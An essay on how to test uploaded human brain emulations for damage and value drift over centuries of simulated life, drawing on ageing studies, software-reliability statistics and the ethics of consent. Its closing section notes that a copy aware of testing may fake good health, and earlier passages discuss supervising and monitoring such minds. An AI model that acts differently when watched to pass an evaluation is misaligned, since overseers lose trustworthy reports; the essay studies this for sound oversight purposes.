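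Harris and colleagues studied people born in Scotland in 1936, whose teachers had rated them at 14 for qualities such as perseverance and self-confidence. At 77, the participants rated themselves, and so did someone who knew them well. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six qualities over the 63 years. This probably exaggerates how much people change, because different people did the rating and only 174 of the original 1,208 took part. When the researchers allowed for differences between raters, the quality "stability of moods" did show significant stability. People also change less from middle age onwards than from adolescence. In another study that Harris and colleagues describe, men took the same personality questionnaire in middle age and again 30 years later, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.74.

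A large change in personality after sixty years is therefore weak evidence of damage. Intelligence is a better guide because people's ability relative to one another changes much less. *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, which used the same Scottish sample, reports a correlation of 0.72 between IQ at 11 and a reading test at 77. *Cohort Profile Update*, on two other groups of Scots, attributes about half of the variation in ability in old age to ability in childhood. But the correlation was lower for reasoning with unfamiliar problems than for the reading test, which consists of saying 50 irregularly spelled words aloud. A copy might therefore keep reading well while its reasoning failed.

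The pattern of decline may also help testers identify damage. In *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change*, Conte, Okely and colleagues (2022) tested a group of Scots between the ages of 70 and 82, starting with 1,091 people. General ability accounted for 71.3% of the differences in how people changed, so someone who declined quickly in memory tended to decline quickly in speed and spatial reasoning as well. If a copy lost its memory while its other abilities stayed intact, testers would have more reason to suspect a fault in the memory model, though some human diseases also affect memory first.

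### Baselines and practice

Testers should give the first full set of tests immediately after the upload, as Linssen and Koene advise, to separate the effects of the new hardware from the person's later feelings about being an upload. If the subject took the same tests before the scan, testers could compare the results directly. A second baseline a few months later would show how the person had adjusted. After that, the operators could test at fixed subjective ages, such as 45, 50 and every tenth birthday, so that copies running at different speeds would take the tests at the same point in their lives.

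People do better on tests they have taken before, even years earlier. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, tested male twins who had served in the US military up to four times over as long as 20 years. At two follow-ups they added men of similar age who had never taken the tests, which let them estimate the gain from practice. Among men who attended every time, the gain was significant on 12 of 30 measures at the first follow-up and on 7 at the third, where the significant gains ranged from 0.23 to 0.35 standard deviations. Practice had also hidden some impairment, since correcting for it raised the share of men with mild cognitive impairment at the third follow-up from 16.3% to 21%.

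*Study protocol for "In-vehicle sensors to detect changes in cognition of older drivers"* combines several remedies for practice effects. The researchers use different versions of a test where they can, and treat the second session as the baseline because most of the gain from practice comes between the first two sessions. Operators of an emulation can avoid the problem by testing only duplicates.

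Testers can also measure how much scores improve with practice. *Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design* describes a way to separate practice from slower change by giving several tests close together and repeating the series after a long gap. Suppose a duplicate started at age 50 scores 50, 54 and 56 points in three sessions, while one started at age 150 scores 50, 51 and 51. The first scores are identical, so a single test at each age would show no change. But the improvement over three sessions has shrunk from six points to one, which suggests that the copy is losing its ability to learn. *Beyond retest gains* supports this approach, reporting that healthy adults whose memory scores improved more than expected after a first test also had better estimated trajectories.

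Testers also have to allow for random variation in scores. The protocol for the drivers uses a reliable change index, which in a common form is

RCI = (later score − earlier score − expected practice gain) / (SD × √(2(1 − r))),

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and *r* is the correlation between scores when the same people take the test twice within a short time. Chance alone takes the index beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Harris and colleagues give an *r* of 0.83 for a well-known reasoning test in people over 50. A change in one person's score then has to exceed about 1.1 standard deviations before testers can be reasonably sure it is real. With 25 duplicates at each age, the threshold would fall to about 0.23, provided their random errors were independent. No human study can test the same person 25 times without practice.

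### Younger controls and different lives

Over a long run, the test itself may change. The operators may install new software, examiners may become stricter, and words in the vocabulary test may fall out of use in the copy's world. When the copy reaches 200, the operators can start a second copy from the checkpoint saved at age 50 and give both the same tests. If the younger copy does worse than it did the first time, something is wrong with the test or the machine. If it does as well as before and only the older one does badly, the older copy has changed. The younger copy should take the tests in surroundings it recognises, since learning that 150 years have passed could upset it enough to lower its score.

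To find out why the older copy has changed, the operators would need branches, which are copies that start from the same checkpoint and live different lives. For example, twenty copies could start at age 50, half in a busy city and half in a quiet village, and testers could examine them at 150.

| What the testers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Memory is worse mainly in the city | Something about life there |
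| Memory is much worse in one copy | A rare event in that copy's life |
| Memory is worse in every copy, but less so with shorter update steps | Numerical error |
| Memory is equally bad in every copy and every version | A fault in the model, or the way minds age |

Linssen and Koene note that it is easy to run versions of an emulation with a different step length or numerical precision. Living brains have no update steps, so a decline that shrinks as the steps get shorter must come at least partly from the computer. If the decline is the same in every version, testers can't tell whether it is damage or ordinary change, because no living person is old enough to show whether a healthy brain would also fail at 150.

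Differences between branches can also be harmful. If life in the city damaged the copies' memory, that would still be damage, even though experience caused it.

### Three signs that values have drifted

Memory tests have right answers, but tests of values don't. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a mind's values have drifted after it learned something new. They had AI systems in mind, but they also discuss emulations, and the signs apply to a person too. If testers examine a surgeon at 150 who was uploaded at 40, a change in her values may be a sign of damage or only of greater wisdom.

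One sign of damage is that the later version wants something that clearly contradicts a value the original stated plainly. At 40 the surgeon wrote that she would never forgive her brother, and at 150 she has forgiven him, but most people would call this growing up. The sign is more useful for promises that were meant to last. If she wrote that she would never operate without consent, and now operates without it, a hospital has good reason to worry. Testers should therefore ask at the first baseline which values she wants to keep even if she later disagrees with them, and which she expects to outgrow.

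Drift may also have occurred if a less informed version hears a short but faithful summary of what the later version wants, and is confident that the later version has broken a rule she never wanted broken. The summary has to be faithful because, as Finnveden and colleagues admit, it is usually easy to make a good decision sound terrible by leaving something out. The younger surgeon would be appalled to hear that her later self let a friend die without an operation that could have saved the friend's life, until she learned that the friend had refused it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest either defining "faithful" strictly or having the less informed version object only when she is very sure.

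A wiser person could still fail a fair version of this test. The surgeon may have believed at 40 that doctors should always prolong life, and changed her mind after sitting with hundreds of dying patients. Reading a summary wouldn't give the younger copy the experience of being with those patients. If she had that experience herself, she would no longer be an independent judge, because she would have become much like the older copy. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest letting the less informed version question the other at length, which would help more with missing facts than with missing experience.

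They also treat it as a sign of drift if someone's later view depends on the order in which that person heard the arguments, or on anything else that person considers irrelevant. Five arguments can be ordered in 120 ways, so the operators could start 120 copies of the 40-year-old surgeon, give each the arguments in a different order, and compare their conclusions. If almost all of them changed their minds in the same way as the older surgeon, her view was probably not an accident, but if they split evenly, it may have been.

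The order test is the fairest one for someone who has become wiser, since good reasons should persuade in any order. But many healthy people would fail it because their convictions depend heavily on whom they met first. A damaged person could also pass. If a missing hormone makes every copy less moved by suffering, all 120 may agree because of that defect. The test is much better at detecting convictions that depend on the order of experiences than faults built into the emulation.

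Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution using such methods could prevent all kinds of change in values, including changes from reflection that most people would want. Testers would need evidence beyond the change itself before calling it damage. If the surgeon has become less compassionate and can no longer recognise fear in a patient's face, a loss of ability may explain the change. If she still recognises fear and can explain why she acts differently, damage is less likely, though people who are unwell can also explain themselves clearly.

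### Who should judge?

If the scan left the original alive, that person has an obvious claim to decide whether the older copy is still someone they would want to become. But most people expect personality to change less than it does, so the original could easily mistake ordinary change for damage. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime, and the respondents put the Big Five personality traits among the most stable. In long-running studies, those traits changed about as much as life satisfaction and self-esteem, and often more.

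A younger copy has the same bias, but the operators can start one whenever they need it, even long after the original has died. According to *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, adolescents tend to go through a period of rebellion and then become more responsible as adults, and few people would let a 15-year-old decide whether the adult they became had gone wrong. A copy aged 40 may be just as poor a judge of the same mind at 240. Finnveden and colleagues add that judges can also drift when they hear the arguments that changed the person they are judging. They suggest keeping some judges away from those arguments, so that these judges can raise the alarm, and resetting the others.

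Testers need the older copy's explanation of the change, because only that copy knows all the reasons for it. But the copy has to assess itself with the mind that may be damaged, and it may fear that an unfavourable verdict will end its life. It therefore shouldn't have the final say on whether its memory or reasoning has failed.

Outsiders are best placed to judge abilities. Examiners could score recordings from ages 50, 150 and 250 without knowing which was which, so that an expectation of decline wouldn't bias their scores. Old friends could notice changes that tests miss. In the Scottish study, people's ratings of themselves at 77 agreed only moderately with ratings by someone who knew them well, so neither can replace the other. But at a speed-up of 1,000, an old friend outside the simulation would have little time to get to know the later person, and friends inside it may have changed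 in the same way.

No outsider can decide for the surgeon which of her values mattered most. But a hospital can reasonably turn her down because she no longer follows its rules, without knowing whether she has grown wiser. This is true even if, at 40, she would have been glad to become who she is now.

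## How much would a clean run prove, and what can cover the rest?

If examiners judge a copy healthy at 300, at least one life from that checkpoint can turn out well. That is weak evidence about how often such lives turn out badly, because an emulation that broke down half the time would still pass a single test half the time. Operators need many runs to estimate the risk. Because the estimate never reaches zero, they also need protection against failures the runs didn't show.

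### The statistics of zero failures

Let *p* be the chance that a copy breaks down within 300 simulated years. Suppose *n* copies start from the same checkpoint and live separate lives, so that what happens to one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them stay well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a perfect record less than 5% likely, which leaves

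p ≤ 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

After one clean run the limit is 95%, which rules out only emulations that almost always fail. After 100 clean runs it is about 3%. For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, since the drug could still cause it. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the 100 copies lived through a war, the limit for copies in wartime is 14%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula because it works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the limit for 100 clean runs rises to 4.5%.

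If the risk is the same every year, the operators can count years instead of lives. A hundred runs give 30,000 clean years, which suggest the risk is at most about 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of breakdown over a millennium could still be as high as 9.5%. Getting that chance below 1% would take about 1,000 runs.

These limits are pessimistic by design. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect. After a clean period *t*<sub>0</sub>, the chance of getting through a further period *t* is

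t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t).

After one clean run of 300 years, the observer should give even odds on another 300 clean years. After 30,000 clean years, the risk of a breakdown in the next thousand is 3.2%, about a third of the upper limit. An investor with many emulations might reasonably plan on the 3.2%, but someone with only one life to upload has good reason to look at the upper limit.

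Rare faults are the main reason to do so many runs. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single 300-year run would have a 6% chance of setting off a fault that rare, while 100 runs would almost certainly set it off.

### What a hundred runs would cost

At a speed-up of 1,000, a hundred simultaneous runs would tie up, for about 110 days, enough computing power to run 100,000 emulations in real time. The costs below assume $1.3 billion in electricity for each run, the rough estimate given earlier.

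| Clean runs | Upper limit on risk over 300 years | Computing power, in real-time emulations | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 | $13 billion |
| 100 | 3% | 100,000 | $130 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 million | $1.3 trillion |

A hundred simultaneous runs would draw about 480 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. Running the copies one after another on a single fast machine would avoid this demand, but it would take 30 years and use just as much electricity in total. More efficient hardware would lower the electricity use in every row of the table, though halving the limit would still double the electricity needed.

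After a failure, more testing is needed to reach the same limit. If one copy in a hundred breaks down and the operators accept the emulation as it is, the limit rises from 3% to 4.7%. If they correct the fault instead, they can't simply keep the 99 clean results, because the correction may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini write that the only apparent way to be sure of a correction is to run the program for a long time and see no failure from it. They also found that later repairs tend to improve reliability less than earlier ones. After 40 failures in tests of one military-style command and control system, the time spent testing was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less often.

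### The same problem in aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced these limits decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. That is 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

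Butler and Finelli also found that testing faster than real time helps in principle, because the testing time shrinks in proportion to the speed-up. A system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and designers normally use its full capacity, so there is no spare speed for testing. They add that someone must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

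An emulation that will be used at ordinary speed avoids the first of these obstacles if much faster machines exist, but one that will be used at the highest available speed doesn't. The results are hard to judge in both cases, because human examiners still work at ordinary speed.

An emulation may not have to meet the standard for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk to patients. A hospital could likewise sensibly employ an emulated surgeon with a 3% chance of breaking down over 300 years, if someone would notice the breakdown in time.

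### Copies that fail together

The bound assumes that the copies' outcomes are independent. Copies of one person share that person's weaknesses, but this doesn't matter if the operators only want to know how often copies from this checkpoint break down. In that case, a hundred copies with separately drawn lives count as a hundred independent tests. If the operators want to know about uploads of other people, they have sampled only one person, and the bound goes back to 95%.

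Shared surroundings are a problem in either case. Suppose the hundred copies live in ten worlds of ten, and a single epidemic or feud determines the outcome for everyone in a world. The operators then have ten tests rather than a hundred, and the limit is 26%.

Copies that share a weakness may also fail together in service. Suppose a hospital network employs 1,000 copies, and each has a true risk of breaking down of 3%. If they break down separately, the network will lose about 30 at different times and can probably manage. If one kind of event breaks all of them, there is a 3% chance of losing all 1,000 at once. The average loss is 30 copies either way, and tests in separate worlds can't show which risk the network faces.

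Employing emulations of different people instead of copies of one person would help less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separate teams can produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder for everyone. The death of a child is also hard on almost anyone, so a shared disaster could break many different emulations.

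If failures may be linked, further clean results can lower confidence in the system. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that this eventually happens when assessors start with too little confidence. They also found cases where a perfect record is less reassuring than one with some failures.

A clean run can make an emulation look less trustworthy, as a made-up example shows. The operators are 60% sure that the emulation is good, meaning that each copy independently has a 1% chance of failing. Otherwise it is bad, meaning that there is a 10% chance that an event in the copies' shared world breaks them all. The chance that 100 copies all survive is 37% if the emulation is good and 90% if it is bad, so a clean run should lower the operators' confidence that it is good from 60% to 38%. If exactly one copy had failed, they could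 have been certain that the emulation was good, because bad copies all fail or all survive.

Testers can give the copies separate worlds so that a common event can't decide the whole test, but they can't easily prove that this has worked. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that fail together a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

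### Beyond the oldest copy

The estimate for a millennium assumed a constant yearly risk, but the faults most worth testing for grow over time. Suppose a hundred copies have reached 300 in good condition. The largest 1,000-year risk consistent with this record depends heavily on how the yearly risk rises after the upload.

| Yearly risk | Upper limit over 300 years | Upper limit over 1,000 years |
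|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3% | 9.5% |
| Proportional to age | 3% | 28% |
| Proportional to the square of age | 3% | 67% |
| Proportional to the cube of age | 3% | 98% |

The runs fit all four rows equally well, so they can't show which is right. They also fit worse possibilities. If memory works like Benna and Fusi's beakers, every copy could pass a memory test at age 300 and still be approaching the age when its memories start to fade much faster.

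Operators can avoid this assumption by testing fewer copies for longer. Thirty runs of 1,000 years take the same amount of computation as a hundred runs of 300. If all thirty copies stay well, the upper limit on the risk over a millennium is 9.5%, however the risk changes with age. The test takes a year instead of 110 days, which seems a short delay for anyone planning a service that lasts a millennium. Estimating the risk beyond 1,000 years would still require the same assumption.

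Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate requires separate tests at each age of interest. Checkpoints make this easier for an emulation than for most systems. To measure the failure rate between ages 290 and 300, operators can start hundreds of copies at 290 and run each to 300. But if all of them come from one older copy, they inherit its history, and someone who reached 290 with a different history may be more likely to fail.

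Predictions beyond the last tested age have to come from understanding what causes failure, because a clean record alone gives engineers nothing to calculate with. If they know that a certain error grows by 0.1% a year, for example, they can calculate when it will become serious.

### Doubts about the test itself

Faster computers make some of the old calculations less discouraging. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject after twenty years and wrote that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. They thought this shifted attention to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also denied having claimed that one numerical limit applied to all software. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

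For an emulation, the equipment includes the simulated world and any shortcuts that make the program faster. A small doubt about these can outweigh a great many clean runs. In slides for an engineering workshop, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a safety analysis that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the real figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong.

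Suppose operators are 95% sure that their fast version and their examiners are sound, and think the risk would be 30% if they weren't. The remaining 5% doubt adds 1.5 percentage points to the risk, and further runs of the same kind won't remove it. The money for those runs would be better spent comparing the fast version with an accurate one.

Clean results also lose some of their value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much a self-driving vehicle's safe record in one setting supports confidence in it in another. In its numerical example, the vehicle has handled 200 scenarios in the new setting without failure. Adding up to 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. That limit depends on what the assessors believed beforehand, so more driving in the old setting can't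 raise it. Confidence about the real world based on simulated centuries would probably have a similar limit, even if the operators had varied the test worlds widely.

Operators should also record failures in detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use the counts cautiously. Their example is a safety monitor that may brake needlessly or fail to brake at all. Similarly, if operators record only that four copies in a thousand failed, assessors can't tell how many became forgetful and how many became violent.

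### What engineers do instead

Butler and Finelli disliked both options they saw for life-critical software, which were to lower the required reliability to a level that engineers can test or to give up on measuring it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that nobody's safety depends on one nearly perfect program. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

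They also favour simple designs, small changes to systems with a good record, and keeping safety functions separate from everything else. Engineers can't simplify a particular person's brain and still call it an emulation of that person, but they can build a simple monitor outside the emulation that pauses the run if the network's activity starts to resemble a seizure. A hospital can require a second surgeon's approval before an irreversible operation. Such measures limit the harm from a breakdown rather than prevent it, and they can work against faults that no test has revealed.

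Small changes are less reliable protection. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large programs reach a point where a correction is as likely to make them worse as better. An emulation company that updates its software every month for 300 years will make 3,600 changes, and a clean run of the first version becomes weaker evidence about each later version.

### Keeping a copy ahead

A test doesn't have to stop when the emulation enters service. One copy can go on living ahead of it, so that any fault that depends on age appears there first. If the copy ahead runs at speed *S*<sub>a</sub> and the emulation in service at *S*<sub>s</sub>, the lead after *t* calendar years is

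L = L<sub>0</sub> + (S<sub>a</sub> − S<sub>s</sub>)t,

where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the lead at the start. The time left to respond to a warning is L/S<sub>s</sub>. The figures below assume that the copy ahead runs at 1,000, the fastest speed available, and begins with a lead of 300 years.

| Speed-up in service | Growth of the lead per calendar year | Warning time from a 300-year lead |
|---|---|---|
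| 1 | 999 years | 300 years |
| 100 | 900 years | 3 years |
| 900 | 100 years | 4 months |
| 1,000 | None | 110 days |

If the test copy and the emulation in service both run at maximum speed from the same starting point, the test copy never gets ahead. This is a serious weakness for emulations valued for thinking fast, because their owners will want to use the best hardware for the work. To give the test copy a lead, they would have to run the emulation in service slower than their machines allow, perhaps while competitors ran theirs at full speed.

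A lead takes a lot of computing power to build up but fairly little to maintain. Once a copy is 300 years ahead of an emulation that runs in real time, it only has to advance one year per calendar year to keep that lead, which takes about as much computing power as running one more emulation at ordinary speed.

As the two lives diverge, however, the older copy becomes less informative about the younger one. Every year, the operators can correct for this by taking a new checkpoint of the emulation in service and running it 50 years ahead, which takes 18 days at a speed-up of 1,000. Each new copy then starts with the memories and habits the emulation has acquired. This would be a good way to detect a slow decline that affects nearly every copy. A single copy would usually miss a danger that affects one copy in twenty, and no copy can experience next year's events before they happen.

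A breakdown in the copy running ahead gives the operators time to find out whether the emulation in service is likely to break down too. They can run more copies from earlier checkpoints and correct any fault the copies share. If they can't correct it, they can retire the emulation before it reaches the age at which the copies broke down.

### Going back to a tested state

Another safeguard is to use Shulman's short-lived copies, so that the emulation never gets old. If no copy works for more than a month, the operators only need to test the first month. They could run 3,600 one-month tests with the computation needed for one 300-year run. If no test failed, the limit on the risk in any month would be about 1 in 1,200, and it would not rise with age because every copy would be equally young.

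In a few jobs, forgetting is an advantage. Shulman imagines inspectors who enforce a treaty between countries that distrust each other. Because the inspectors regularly return to a saved state, a country can let them see its secrets with less fear that they will later use what they learned to attack it.

Most jobs reward experience, which a reset erases. A surgeon who returns to the same checkpoint every January never has more than a year's experience of the work. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson adds that relying on brief copies of one version could greatly reduce innovation. He argues that copies assigned to different tasks will adapt in different ways, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

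The operators could keep some of the learning by moving the checkpoint forward. After the surgeon has worked for five years, they would save her state, test it in a fast run and, if it passed, use it for later resets. Shulman likewise suggests taking new snapshots when a copy has learned what a longer job requires. But each new state may differ slightly from the last, and forty acceptable changes could add up to a person nobody would have accepted at the start. Examiners should therefore compare every new state with both the first one and the previous one.

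For work that needs long experience, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having less experienced minds supervise. The supervisors might not understand the reason for every decision, but they could stop the most harmful ones and retest the experienced worker frequently. Majority votes among copies with slightly different backgrounds could also cancel random changes in values, but not a change that affects all the copies in the same way. At the extreme, an institution could avoid any experience or argument that might change its members' minds, though it would then have to give up much of philosophy and perhaps technological progress too.

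Hanson doubts that so much control is necessary. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the benefits of cooperation among copies with different values, as they do among people. This is reasonable for an emulation with an ordinary job, since an employer can dismiss an emulated surgeon whose values have changed, but it is less convincing for an emulation powerful enough to ignore its contract.

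### Committing by stages

Operators can also limit how much depends on the emulation at any time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. Nobody can show before certification that a new aircraft type will fly safely for its whole service life. But there may be enough evidence to expect safe flight for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, they add to the evidence for the next six months, when more aircraft will be flying.

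*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how quickly such a commitment can grow. The assessors first state how confident they are that the system has no fault that could ever cause an accident. The calculation then assumes the worst about everything else and gives the further period for which they can be 95% confident of no accident. The last column applies this calculation to one clean run of 300 years.

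| Confidence before the test that there is no fault | Further period, as a multiple of the clean period | After 300 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1,500 years |
| 82% | 1 | 300 years |
| 50% | 0.2 | 60 years |
| 7% | 0.04 | 12 years |

Even sceptical assessors can therefore justify a short appointment, because a fault that causes frequent breakdowns would probably have appeared during the 300 years, and one that causes them rarely probably won't appear in the next twelve years.

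These figures are optimistic for an emulation, because the method requires the system, its surroundings and the risk to stay constant, whereas an emulation learns and may become more fragile with age. Bishop and colleagues think that only very simple systems could plausibly be free of faults, and a brain is not one of them. They also describe a version of the method for systems with a tiny but non-zero risk. A single accident would destroy the confidence built by a clean record.

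The further period is also measured in the combined operating time of all copies, so a growing workforce uses it up sooner. With a multiple of five and new copies entering service at a steady rate, one clean calendar year justifies about 1.45 more years. A company that has watched one copy run cleanly for five years shouldn't take that record as evidence that a thousand copies will be safe for the next five.

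An employer can commit in stages, but a person can't give up a biological life gradually. If scanning leaves the brain intact, the closest equivalent is for the original to keep living while the evidence accumulates. If someone is scanned at 40 and lives to 80, a copy running 1,000 times faster than real time could live 40,000 simulated years in that period. The original isn't a backup of the emulation, because their experiences diverge after the scan, but keeping both avoids staking everything on the emulation.

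If the emulation broke down after 200 years, the operators could still restart the person from the first checkpoint, even after a destructive scan, provided they had kept a working version of the original software. The restarted person would have lost two centuries of memories and most of their friends.

How much risk to accept also depends on the alternative to being scanned. If the evidence still allowed a 26% chance of breakdown within 300 years, a healthy 40-year-old would be unwise to undergo a destructive scan, but that evidence might be more than enough for someone who expects to die next month.

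## Would it be right to run such a test?

The operators would learn from a breakdown in the test, but the emulation would have to live through it. The more faithful the emulation is, the more a long run reveals about how uploaded people will fare, and the stronger the case that the emulation is a person too. A hundred runs of 300 years would contain 30,000 years of life, some of it spent in the breakdowns the operators are looking for.

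Using a poorer emulation would not avoid the problem. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation called Emma, who is tested on a far larger scale. Her makers build her from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is confused at first and goes through something like dreaming or psychosis before she can think clearly. She then lives through about 10 million subjective years of tests in just under two calendar years. An emulation in Emma's early state would be useless for predicting how a good one ages, but it might still suffer.

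### Is the copy a person?

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They add that two beings with the same abilities and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If both claims are true, a fast run is an experiment on human subjects. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* supports this with a thought experiment in which you wake up after doctors have copied your brain and can't tell whether you are the original or the copy, and concludes that both minds deserve equal weight. A test copy could eventually tell that it was the copy, because it would remember living for 200 years, but a longer life would hardly make it matter less.

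Others would act on the possibility that emulations are conscious without deciding whether they are. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. The bioethics site BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that any emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. By that standard, the operators couldn't shut a human emulation in an artificial village for life, because they couldn't do that to the person they scanned without her agreement. Even a sceptic who gives emulations a 10% chance of being conscious should expect a hundred runs to contain, on average, 3,000 years of experience.

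Some philosophers deny that computation alone can produce experience. John Searle, whose view Bostrom and Shulman reject, argued that a simulated mind is no more a mind than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes a more specific objection from Eric Mandelbaum, that consciousness may depend on the way real neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. A program that reproduces only the neurons' wiring and firing would then lack consciousness. If either objection applies to the emulation being tested, it would not suffer during the test.

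This view permits the test but removes one of the main reasons for it. A hospital that only wants a reliable surgeon could run the copies with a clear conscience. But a man who hopes to survive as an upload can't rely on this view, because an emulation that feels nothing during the test would feel nothing afterwards either, and he would have given up his life for a machine that behaves like him. A company can't consistently sell uploading as survival while dismissing its test subjects as mere software. The test couldn't show whether the copies are conscious, since a conscious copy and an unconscious one that carried out the same computation would give the same answers for 300 years.

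Moral status may not depend on feeling at all. Linssen and Koene list other proposed grounds, such as self-awareness and the capacity for self-motivated activity, and report no agreement on which are necessary or sufficient. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza note in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that rational capacities would matter most on a broadly Kantian view. A copy that passed the reasoning tests would plausibly have those capacities whether or not it felt anything. The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, calls for answers to such questions before the technology matures, and the first person in a fast run would need them before the run started.

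### Who can agree to the test?

Emma never had the chance to agree beforehand. She is a blend of thousands of people, so no earlier person's decision was hers, and Bradley and Saad point out that her makers could get her consent only after shaping her to give it. A copy of one volunteer is in a better position, because if the volunteer agrees to the test before her scan, every copy wakes up remembering that she agreed and why.

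Her consent is still weaker than it looks. If the scan leaves her alive, she goes home while the copies live through the 300 years, so she should decide as if she were certain to wake up inside the simulation. Her decision also commits a hundred people. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, partly because an unusually compliant one can be copied in huge numbers. If 999 out of 1,000 people refused the test, the operators could still make all hundred copies from the one who agreed. Bradley and Saad add that consent needs stronger evidence when a procedure mainly benefits others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. But nobody can be well informed about living to 300, because the test is meant to find out what happens.

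Consent given at 40 also can't bind the same person at 240, who may have different values and barely remember the promise. The operators would have to ask for consent again, perhaps every simulated year, or 30,000 times over the hundred runs. If a copy becomes too ill to answer, someone else has to decide for it. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests a guardian, such as a review board or an attorney, for digital minds that can't consent to their own creation. An earlier version of the copy might be a better choice. Bostrom and Shulman propose letting saved earlier states of a digital mind veto later changes to it. The operators could likewise run a checkpoint from before the illness and ask it whether the test should continue.

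The right to withdraw means little if the only alternative to the test is deletion, because a copy that wants to live will then agree to almost anything. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether human emulations have a right to live in real time so that they can take part in society. The fast run prevents this, so a copy that withdraws should be able to live at ordinary speed, in contact with the outside world. That would cost about $4.2 million a year for each copy, by the earlier estimate of electricity use, which is a good reason to start with only a few.

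Requests to leave must also take effect quickly. At a speed-up of 1,000, a committee that meets once a week could take 19 years of the copy's life to reply. The program should therefore pause the run as soon as the copy asks to leave, so that no time passes for the copy while the committee decides.

Somebody has to make the operators keep these promises. Chomanski argues that emulations would be extremely vulnerable, because whoever controls the computer controls everything they need. He compares creating one to accepting an offer from a genie, who will let a frozen embryo grow into a child only if the child's body contains a device that lets one man change its personality or kill it. Accepting would be harmless in a world of perfectly just people and clearly wrong in a world of sadists, so in the real world the answer depends on institutions. Chomanski finds little solid evidence that research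 review boards protect their subjects well.

He would rather let emulations choose between competing protection agencies and pay for the service from their earnings. If uploading preserves personal identity, people could sign contracts with an agency before the scan. That would suit a volunteer for the test, since a copy confined to a fast simulation could not compare agencies.

### Should the copy know?

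Operators have a reason to hide the test from the copy. A copy that knows it is being examined may fake good health, or stay calm in a fire because it assumes the fire is staged. In Bradley and Saad's example, Emma's makers often deceive her into thinking she has escaped into the real world, to see what she does. Bradley and Saad count this deception among ten ways her makers plausibly wrong her, and they think it makes informed consent impossible.

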